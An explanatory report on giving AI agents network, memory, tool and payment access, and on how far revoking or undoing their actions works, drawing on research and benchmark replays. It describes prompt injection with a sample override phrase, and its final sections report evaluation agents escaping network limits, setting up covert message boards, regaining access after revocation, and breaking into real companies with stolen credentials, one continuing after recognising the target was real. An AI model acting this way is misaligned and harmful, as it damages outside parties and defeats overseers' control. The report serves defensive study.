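# Giving AI agents network, memory, tool and payment access: in what order, and how far each can be taken back

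## What an AI agent is given, and by whom

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about a hotel bill, while an agent can also open the company's claim form, fill it in and submit it. How much an agent can do depends on the model's ability and on what its developers and users let it use: the internet, a machine to run code on, a lasting memory, other people's software, and money. A grant is a decision to let an agent use one of these under stated conditions.

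For years, "agent" had no settled definition. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about large language models (LLMs), collected 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on a short one in September 2025: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts more weight on an agent's discretion to decide how to get the job done, where older automation followed a fixed script. That discretion is why access matters so much, since nobody has written down in advance which tools the agent will use, or on what.

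### From model to agent

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or load a web page. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns that text into actions. The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and a list of tools with the format for calling each one. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its input, such as a command to run. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a reply for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

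Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Liu's report for the United Nations University, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, browsers and databases the agent works on, and from the platform, which is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users. Many of the controls on access are in the harness. Its settings determine which tools appear in the list, which calls run immediately, and which wait at an approval gate until a person agrees. Liu summarizes one layer of the harness with a question: "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?"

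Because the model only proposes actions, people can change what an agent may use without retraining anything. They can add a tool to the list, delete one, or restrict one. Bolin's sample configuration for Codex, for example, includes a web search tool but sets its external web access to "false". This also leaves plenty of room for mistakes, and Anthropic warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness or a tool that allows too much.

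### Five grants and an office assistant

Anthropic illustrates the loop with an expense claim. A user asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the figure for the cap, so it asks the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and continues once the user agrees. If a company built this into an office assistant that handled travel and expenses for all its staff, the assistant could use five kinds of access.

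Network access lets the assistant send requests to systems outside its own environment, for instance to compare fares on airlines' websites. The sending half has its own name, outbound access, because a request can carry data out as well as bring an answer back.

Code execution lets an agent write and run programs, such as a script that converts forty receipts in three currencies and adds them up. Developers often confine this to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In the version that OpenAI hosts for other developers, the model proposes commands and the platform runs them in an isolated workspace with its own file system and restricted network access. A sandbox confines only what runs inside it, though. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the tool for running commands. Outside tools connected through the Model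 Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and software, have to enforce their own limits. So the assistant might add up the receipts inside the sandbox and file the claim through an expense tool outside it.

Persistent memory is information the assistant keeps from one session to the next, for example that one traveller wants an aisle seat, or that finance sends back any hotel bill that isn't itemised. Some of it may be stored in ordinary files. Liu describes coding agents that take some of their working instructions from project notes and "skill" files, so editing a file changes how the agent behaves.

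A connected account is a person's existing account, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a login to the expense system, that the agent can also use. The agent gets access through a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on the account. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes how ChatGPT connects to Google Drive, Outlook and other services through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to act on an account at another without handing over the password. Anyone who steals a token can use it, so some designs keep credentials away from the agent. In two of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an intermediary holds the credential and makes the request on the agent's behalf.

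Payment rights let the assistant spend money, for example to book the hotel, and can come with conditions. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), an agreement between Visa and OpenAI would let users cap spending, limit which merchants an agent can buy from and require approval, while Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds.

The five kinds of access overlap. An assistant that can sign in to an airline's website, where the traveller has stored a card, may be able to buy a ticket without being granted payment access. Products also give agents several kinds of access at once. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot, an always-on agent launched in September 2026, has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. The Japanese launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026),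 says that more than 4,000 apps are available, and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

### What an agent can reach and what it may do

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes affordances from permissions, both of which are commonly called "access". Affordances are the resources and openings an AI system has for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. In the playbook's example, an agent can technically reach a social media site and read the posts there, but has no permission to publish any. An agent may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, in which case it can't use the permission until someone supplies the connection.

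How reliable a limit is depends on where the company sets it. Suppose the office assistant may email only the travel agency. The company could write that rule into the prompt, have the harness block messages to any other recipient, or issue a credential that works only for the agency's address. The rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas the harness check or the narrow credential holds even if the model tries to email someone else.

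Restrictions also get lost when a permission is converted from one form to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service can correctly validate that credential and still deliver the summary to Bob.

Access of this kind that the agent doesn't need can be dangerous even if the agent works as intended, because its user is not the only person who can steer it. Prompt injection is the practice of hiding instructions in content an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. Anthropic's example is an agent searching an inbox where one email tells it to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. The attack works because the harness, as it runs the agent's loop, adds whatever a tool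 returns to the same prompt that holds the user's request, and the model has no sure way to tell text it should obey from text it should only read. A fake hotel confirmation could carry such instructions to the office assistant. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for them, but concedes that all its safeguards together are "not a guarantee". It adds that a more open environment gives attackers more ways in, and that more tools let them do more once they are in.

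Least privilege is a standard principle in computer security, and it means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. Stix and colleagues recommend that decision-makers apply it to AI agents by first asking whether an agent needs a given affordance at all, then limiting its permissions to the minimum the task requires.

The minimum permissions an agent needs are hard to determine because the agent chooses how to do the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for writing the same report. In one, the agent processes approved records locally, and in the other it retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the report doesn't require them. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already holds, and propose wider ones only if it finds none. Stix and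 colleagues acknowledge that the limits least privilege puts on an agent also make it less useful, and they expect economic pressure to weaken those limits over time.

### Who does the granting

Several parties decide what the office assistant is given. The developer sets the defaults. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, for example, announces that dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers. The organisation that deploys the agent then sets policy, and OpenAI gives administrators a central directory to control which apps their business users can connect. The employee gives the final approval. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the agent could read a calendar freely but need approval for every invitation. Outside services such as the mail provider or card network also determine what a given credential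 can do.

Each of these decisions limits the ones below it. Zhou and Zhang describe a grant as giving the agent part of the user's own authority, within the limits of organisational policy. An employee who is not allowed to book business class therefore cannot authorise the assistant to book it.

The user's final click is a weaker check than it appears. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests when a task takes dozens of actions, and its coding product now offers a mode for reviewing and editing the whole plan before anything happens. A click can also widen access partway through a task. In the receipts example, the user asked for an expense claim and ended up giving the agent access to the shared drive because the agent suggested it for a sensible reason. Stix and colleagues want decision-makers to plan for the possibility that future systems will manipulate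 poorly informed users into granting more access.

Suppose the company intends its assistant to have all five kinds of access eventually. The assistant ends up with the same access in any order, so the order can matter only because it affects what the company learns about the assistant at each step and what the assistant, or somebody who has hijacked it, could do with the access it holds so far. If something goes wrong, the company will want to take access back. Withdrawing a grant stops further use of it but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes drafting an email as reversible, but sending one to an outsider, executing a trade or deleting a database as irreversible. The office assistant will often both draft and send emails. Does the order of its grants matter, and which of them can the company undo?

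## What taking access back can and cannot undo

Suppose the office assistant emails one client's travel budget to another client, and the company then withdraws the assistant's access to the mailbox. The assistant cannot send any more email, but the budget is still in the wrong inbox. Withdrawing access is called revocation, while restoring things to how they were before the agent acted is called reversal. Reversal takes separate work and is sometimes impossible.

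Switching off a grant normally disables only the credential, the token that lets the assistant into the mailbox. A withdrawal may also have to reach three other things. Submitted operations are requests the assistant has already handed to somebody else's system, such as a message waiting in an outgoing queue. Stored data is everything the assistant copied while it had access, including the budget spreadsheet, a summary of it and any notes in its memory. Effects on outsiders are what other people have received, learned or done because of the assistant's actions.

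### One email at four stages

Zhou and Zhang argue that how much revocation prevents depends on how far an operation has got. The misdirected email went through four stages: the assistant read the budget on the shared drive, saved a summary in its workspace and submitted a message to the mail service, which delivered it.

Revoking access to the drive before the assistant reads the budget is enough, provided the revocation covers every route to the drive. This can be hard to ensure when several people or agents delegate to the same agent. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, withdraws individual links in a network of delegations, and a shared agent stays usable while at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. If the travel and finance teams had both delegated work to the assistant, it would keep running after the travel team withdrew. The finance team would want that,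 but a travel manager might wrongly believe the assistant had lost access.

Once the summary is in the workspace, removing the assistant's access to the drive blocks future reads, but the assistant can still use the summary. The company then needs to control the summary itself, for example by adding a check in the harness that stops it from leaving the workspace, or by deleting it along with anything the assistant has derived from it.

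Revoking the assistant's credential does not cancel a request that the mail service has already accepted. The company then depends on what the service can do. Some services can cancel a pending request, recognise a duplicate, or report whether a request went through, but a given service may offer only some of these functions.

A timeout makes things worse, because if the connection drops after the assistant submits the message, nobody at the company knows whether the service sent it. Revoking the grant at that point blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first went through. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation behind it until the service confirms what happened. The record matters even more when the request was a purchase that counts against a shared limit.

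Revoking access cannot undo the email once it has been delivered. The recipient has the budget and may have read it, forwarded it or based a quote on it.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, measured both stopping and restoring in one system. Their prototype, TaskVM, supervises agents that work by clicking and typing in ordinary applications. When a user pauses the agent and changes the goal, TaskVM discards any action that the agent proposed under the old goal and has not yet carried out, but it does not reverse actions already under way. TaskVM respected the limits on pausing and stopping in all 36 benchmark tasks. Although it was designed for recovery, it restored the protected earlier state in only four of the six trials that called for it, a very small sample. Two comparison agents, tested in three and five such trials, restored nothing because they had no restore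 command.

### Restoration and compensation

If a company revokes an agent's access too late to prevent an unwanted action, it can try to restore the earlier state exactly or compensate for the effect. For example, it can restore a calendar entry from a saved earlier version. Compensation is a later action that offsets an effect without erasing it, such as refunding a traveller for a double charge, where both the charge and the refund stay on the card statement.

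Compensation in this sense comes from database research. Long-running transactions hold on to database resources and delay the shorter transactions waiting for them. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions run "to amend a partial execution".

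The drawback of splitting is that each step takes effect as soon as it completes, so other people can see and use its results before the saga has finished. Suppose the system books a flight and a hotel for a trip, then finds that the train is full. It can cancel both bookings, but the airline may keep a fee, and somebody else may have given up on the flight because it looked full. An ordinary database rollback has no such effects, because nobody else sees the intermediate state.

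Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a failure by trying a different tool, which defeats safeguards that expect an identical retry. They also note that a refund may help after a mistaken purchase but cannot reverse an unauthorised disclosure. If an assistant discloses a budget to the wrong client, for example, it cannot make the client forget it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

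- Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is to undo the action must already have the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might record every detail of the old calendar and still give the assistant no power to restore it.

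Revoking an agent's access can prevent it from undoing its own actions. If the assistant has overwritten the travel calendar and the company then cancels its calendar access, a person has to restore the saved copy. It would often be better to stop new work, run any undo steps that need the agent's access, and then cancel the credential. The exception is when the company suspects that an attacker is steering the agent, because leaving it connected is then the greater risk. Waghmare and Sufi's tests did not cover recovery after a revocation.

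### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs sort agents' actions into five classes. Their software classifies each tool call before the agent makes it, and an operator can use the class to decide which calls need a person's approval. They also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
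|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | Act autonomously | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The prior state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time | 39 |
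| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect beyond recall or compensation | Never act autonomously | 115 |

The most serious effect of a call determines its class, and the software treats any call it does not recognise as R4. The agent may take an R4 action only if a person authorises it. Sending content to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can later delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it. The misdirected budget is therefore R4, and so is every correctly addressed email to a client.

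The same tool can fall into different classes depending on its input. A rule can lower the class for a narrowly defined, harmless form of a call, but such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally reads data, may call a function that does more than read. Operators can also lower a file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but the edit returns to its original class if the software cannot confirm that the copy exists. A saved copy never lowers the class of a payment or a disclosure.

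Of the 203 tools in the registry that change something (those outside R0), 115, or more than half, are labelled R4, meaning the change is irreversible. This count doesn't reflect how often agents use each tool, and they may use some constantly and others never. The labels are also drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI assistance.

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and disagreed with about half of the draft labels. Sufi declined to rate two tools for lack of evidence and agreed with the registry on 75 of the other 148, choosing a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. Agreement was good at the two ends of the scale, with matches for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. But the sample included all 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable (R1), and Sufi kept only one of them in that class.

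The check was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Some of the disagreement came from different readings of the rules, such as whether a notification sent as a side effect counts as disclosure. But if Sufi's ratings are right, the errors would mostly be in the dangerous direction. Of the 31 tools in R1, the class in which an agent may change something first and tell people afterwards, 30 would move to classes that require prior approval or a pre-approved budget.

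Operators without a registry could rely on the hints that the Model Context Protocol lets toolmakers attach to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared classes based on these hints with those in a registry for 481 tools, and found that 118 were classed differently. Their method for converting hints into classes cannot assign R2, because no hint describes compensation. For 61 tools, the difference in class changed whether the agent would need approval. It would need approval for 41 of them only under the hints, and for the other 20 only under the registry.

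### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether the classes would catch harmful actions, using 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, and τ²-bench tests them on customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. All the runs used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each recorded call, the researchers worked out whether a given rule would have paused it for approval.

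The researchers' own rule, the session guard, combines the classes with a record of what the agent has done so far. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. The researchers compared it with a read/write rule, which only separates reading from changing things, and a rule that reacts only to high-severity actions. Attackers reached their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace that success to a particular action in 29 of them.

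| Rule | Attack actions gated, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity rule | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard's 11 extra catches all depend on the assumption that fetching a web page may expose data. A page request can carry information in its address, so an agent that seems only to be reading can also be leaking data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated page fetches as ordinary reads, the count fell back to 18. The improvement therefore comes more from that assumption than from the five classes.

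Nine additional approval requests over 1,209 runs add little, but only because the read/write rule already triggers so many. Of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the session guard without an approval request. Anthropic has found that users start to tune out repeated requests.

The replay also did not measure harm prevented, because nobody approved or refused anything, and a real refusal would have changed what the agent did next. The count of 29 attacks excludes 18 successful ones that the researchers could not trace to an action. Waghmare and Sufi have not run a trial with live agents and users, but they list one among the next steps.

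### Undoing an action without undoing other people's work

The same researchers tested undo procedures on text files, on Git, which programmers use to track versions, and on SQLite, a small database. In the file tests, a colleague sometimes edited the file after the agent did. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy always brought back the original text, but it also erased any later edit by the colleague. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent. When a colleague had, this method kept their work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, did best. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

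Git's undo command fully reversed an ordinary commit, which is a saved set of changes. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the command restored the files but lost Git's markers for the unfinished merge. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's.

In one SQLite test, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. The undo succeeded in restoring the database to its exact original state, but it also deleted the other person's row. In another test, SQLite's standard rollback command could not undo an agent's update because the update had become permanent before the tool returned. Saving the old values beforehand made the update reversible, as long as nobody had changed the same row in the meantime.

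Even closing a browser tab could not always be fully undone. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a simple text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered a draft from a rich-text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about undoing, and used small artificial files and databases, so their results can't be used to estimate how often undoing fails in real offices. The results do show that an undo on a shared system can't be judged by whether the data matches the old version, because it also has to keep whatever colleagues have added since. There is more to keep the longer the company takes to notice the mistake.

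### Tools built with their own undo step

An undo is much easier to prepare before an action than after it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University for several agents that work on the same files or servers at once. Each tool that changes something has a "prepare" step that saves whatever the undo will need, an "exec" step that makes the change, and a "reverse" step that restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the prepare step copies the database's structure and rows, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.

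CoAgent can also undo an action after other agents have acted. It puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. If a change arrives late and conflicts with changes by agents further down the order, the software can undo those changes one by one, apply the late one, and then reapply them. This goes further than restoring a saved file, but it works only if every agent makes every change through a registered tool. The system has no record of edits that a colleague makes to the file by hand.

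Writing three-part tools for everything would be laborious, so Lyu and colleagues gave the job to another agent. It could read the target system, a Kubernetes cluster (a set of services running under common management software), but not change it. It wrote tools as the working agents requested them. After 71 tasks of finding and repairing faults, the library held 25 tools. Twelve of these made changes, and all 12 had a working reverse.

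Agents with this library completed 63 of the 71 tasks, against 45 for an agent with only a command line, and took a fifth less time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the list of tools, which gave the agents a kind of checklist of likely faults. The agents therefore improved with the undo steps in place, though not because of them. However, a cluster is a favourable place to try undo steps, because many changes there are to settings that software can restore, such as the number of running copies of a service.

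CoAgent provides no way to undo external emails or payments. It marks these tools as unrecoverable and holds their calls until every agent earlier in the order has finished. Other actions can be undone only until the agent's session is final, when the software clears the saved material. For the office assistant, CoAgent's approach would protect the drafts and calendar entries but could only delay the emails and payments.

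### The reversibility ratio of a task

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a single number for how much of a task an agent could take back. They sort actions into four classes modelled on sagas. Idempotent actions, in their usage, change nothing in the outside world. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions have only an acceptable substitute for one, and irreversible actions have neither. The reversibility ratio of a task is then:

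ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

Suppose the office assistant has eight tools for planning a trip. Four look things up, two edit drafts, one books a hotel with a cancellation fee, and one makes payments. The lookup and draft-editing tools count as reversible, so the share of reversible tools is 6/8, or 0.75. Removing the payment tool raises it to 6/7, or about 0.86.

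Zhai and colleagues consider users who change their minds while an agent is working. If the new instructions conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, somebody has to bear the cost of compensation. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy them. A better model would not help at that point, because the action itself cannot be undone. This follows from the definitions, but it matters in practice because toolmakers can add cancellation functions or make actions reversible by default, and planners can leave irreversible steps until late.

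The experiments used simulated tools for planning events, arranging travel and publishing reports. In each run, the user's instructions changed just after the agent first took an action it could not exactly undo. One method rolled back only as far as the earliest conflicting action. It averaged 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41.

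The selective method's quality score fell from 3.70 when every tool was idempotent or reversible to 2.92 when only a quarter were. But the score of an agent that knew the revised instructions from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so some of the decline had nothing to do with undoing actions. The simulation also left out hotels that refuse to cancel.

The ratio is too crude for deciding which access to grant. It ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much damage the tool can do, so a hotel booking tool with a small cancellation fee lowers the ratio as much as an unlimited payment tool. It also counts fetching a web page as having no effect, and under that assumption 11 of the 29 attack actions in Waghmare and Sufi's replay would have gone ahead without approval.

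Researchers also disagree about which class an action belongs in. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put email to outsiders in R4, and Lyu and colleagues mark it as unrecoverable. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a budget, so the class has to depend on what the message contains.

### Harm from actions that can be undone

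An action can be fully reversible and still do serious harm. Suppose the assistant cancels a traveller's hotel room by mistake and rebooks the same room at the same price the next morning. The booking is restored, but the traveller has already spent the night at the station. Any plan to grant the most reversible access first would have to account for such cases.

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a compensable action can hurt people before the compensation arrives, and they do not offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity. They place changes to access and availability in R3 even when the technical undo is easy, which covers some of the worst cases. But their policy for R1 is to act first and notify afterwards, so any harm lasts at least until somebody reads the notice. In the replay, saving copies before certain file edits removed 15 requests for approval, 14 of them from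 runs that contained an attempted attack. The software could have restored every file, and the rule still gated all 29 attack actions, but no person would have looked at those 15 edits in advance.

The high-severity rule gated only nine of the 29 attack actions, so judging by severity alone would not have been enough either. A company needs to know both how bad an action could be and whether anyone could put it right.

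Customers often want something irreversible, and an agent that may never do it cannot finish the job. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate that blocks a call unless the software can find a sequence of undo steps that scores above a set threshold. The weakest step determines the score. In tests with six models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks, the gate raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. The best performer on those tasks, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse with the gate in all three domains, and its retail score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores count completed tasks, not harm avoided, so some of the blocked calls may have been worth blocking.

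## Network access

The office assistant needs the network to compare fares, but every search on an airline's website also gives the airline information, such as where and when a client's staff are travelling. Companies can limit network access to anything from no connection to the open internet, and these limits differ in what the assistant can send as well as what it can receive.

### Degrees of access

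OpenAI keeps the network off by default for its coding agent, Codex. Software projects usually need outside code to run, so the cloud version of Codex works in two phases, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes. Setup scripts with network access first install what the project needs. The system then removes any secrets the scripts used, such as passwords, and the agent starts work offline. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that the agent may still come across a prompt injection, even in the documentation of an installed package. But while offline, the agent cannot send anything to the attacker.

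There are several steps between this and the open internet:

| Degree of access | What comes in | What can go out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only what people or setup scripts supplied beforehand | Nothing |
| Packages through an intermediary | Software from public registries | Package names, plus anything an agent gets the intermediary to pass on |
| Cached pages | Stored copies of web pages, possibly out of date | Requests to the operator of the cache, but not to the websites |
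| Download-only requests | Live pages and files | Whatever fits in the address of a request |
| Allowed sites | Whatever those sites hold | Whatever those sites accept, including uploads |
| Unrestricted | Anything | Anything, to anyone |

A package is ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry. A company can run its own service that fetches packages and keeps copies for its agents to install, so the agents never contact the registry. The agents then have no direct internet connection, but the service does, so their isolation depends on how well the service resists misuse.

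Limiting an agent to cached pages does more to keep data from leaking out. Codex's web search uses cached pages by default, from an index OpenAI maintains. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that ChatGPT users at higher risk of attack can turn on to limit browsing in a similar way. Because no live request leaves OpenAI's network, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can't receive data through its browsing. An attacker can still hijack the agent through an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. Cached pages also go out of date, so an assistant couldn't rely on them to compare today's fares.

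A service called a cache may be able to reach live sites as well as serve stored pages. One in OpenAI's research environment could do both. On 26 May 2026, agents went through it to create a repository on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, using credentials that other people had left publicly exposed.

Download-only access limits an agent to web requests that retrieve information. Codex users can set this up by allowing only the three request methods that retrieve a page or information about it, and blocking those that submit, change or delete something. This stops the agent from submitting a form or uploading a file in the ordinary way. But the agent can still send data out, because opening a page sends the site the requested address, and sites commonly log those addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. An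 injection could get the office assistant to request an address containing a client's budget. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard treats page fetches as possible leaks.

A list of allowed sites limits where an agent can send requests. OpenAI offers Codex users a preset list of 71 domains, chosen because programmers often download software from them. They include GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Both accept contributions from the public, so an agent that can reach them may be able to publish there. Agents published on both sites in the incidents described below. Users can combine the list with the download-only limit, which makes publishing much harder.

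Lists also have gaps. GitHub runs its coding agent, Copilot, behind a firewall that allows a list of package sources by default. The firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its command tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. The administrators of a single repository can also widen access by adding sites to the organisation's list, unless the organisation's owners forbid it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot posts a warning with the address and the command that tried to reach it, so the company can review the request before deciding whether to allow such access.

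How long the access lasts is a separate choice. On a user's own computer, Codex asks for approval before it runs a command that needs the network, so the user can decide case by case. In the cloud, the user sets internet access for a whole environment, and the setting applies to every task there until somebody changes it.

### Access that agents obtained for themselves

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems. The agents had reached the internet in a different way each time. All three had switched off safeguards that normally come with the public models, to measure the models' full capabilities, and the tasks required breaking into something. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an office assistant would misbehave, but they are much better evidence of what happens when a company tries to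 take network access back.

OpenAI's agents had not been given internet access when they took ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said their network access was limited to installing packages through an internal service. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

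The problem began two months earlier, during training, when, according to OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no connection to fetch them. On 8 May it tried to reach the internet through the package service, one of the few tools it had, and failed. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May some of these agents had reached the internet through the service.

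An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the messages and the disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents both as warnings that the company failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

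OpenAI first withdrew access only after heavy agent activity had brought down the package service late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service, stopped giving new runs the credential that many had shared, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and restricted the requests agents could make. It restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

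This closed the old route, since three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt service had been running for less than two days, agents were on the public internet again.

OpenAI had revoked the credentials and fixed the known flaws, but agents could still reach a service that had its own internet connection. That arrangement had made the escape possible, and the agents found new flaws in the service. They still had a reason to look for flaws, because agents that were stuck on a task went online to find the answer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

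The research model had also been in training while the message board and the internet access existed. Rebuilding the service deleted the agents' notes but couldn't remove anything the model had learned. On 8 July its agents set up a new message board by a different method. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some earlier cases of improvised communication, which probably made the model more likely to try it again.

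Between 10 and 13 July, agents collected Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to break into the company's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained access, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

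The second withdrawal went much further. OpenAI first blocked all outbound access from the research environment and later removed the package service from it. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the workloads using the research model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family that it had missed.

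An agent can also gain access through something another agent left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. The revocation of 5 July could not have prevented this, because the key was created later. But the incident shows why OpenAI had to search for what agents had left behind as well as shut off access.

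### Access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest was in April.

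These agents could reach the internet without bypassing any restriction. Irregular, an outside company that works with Anthropic on such tests, ran the environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connected. Anthropic believed it was off and had written in the prompt that the model had no internet access and was in a simulation. The task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's machines. Given that task and the prompt, the models had reason to think the real machines they came across were part of the exercise.

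In four of the six runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target, it found the real company and attacked it. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of real data in a database. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

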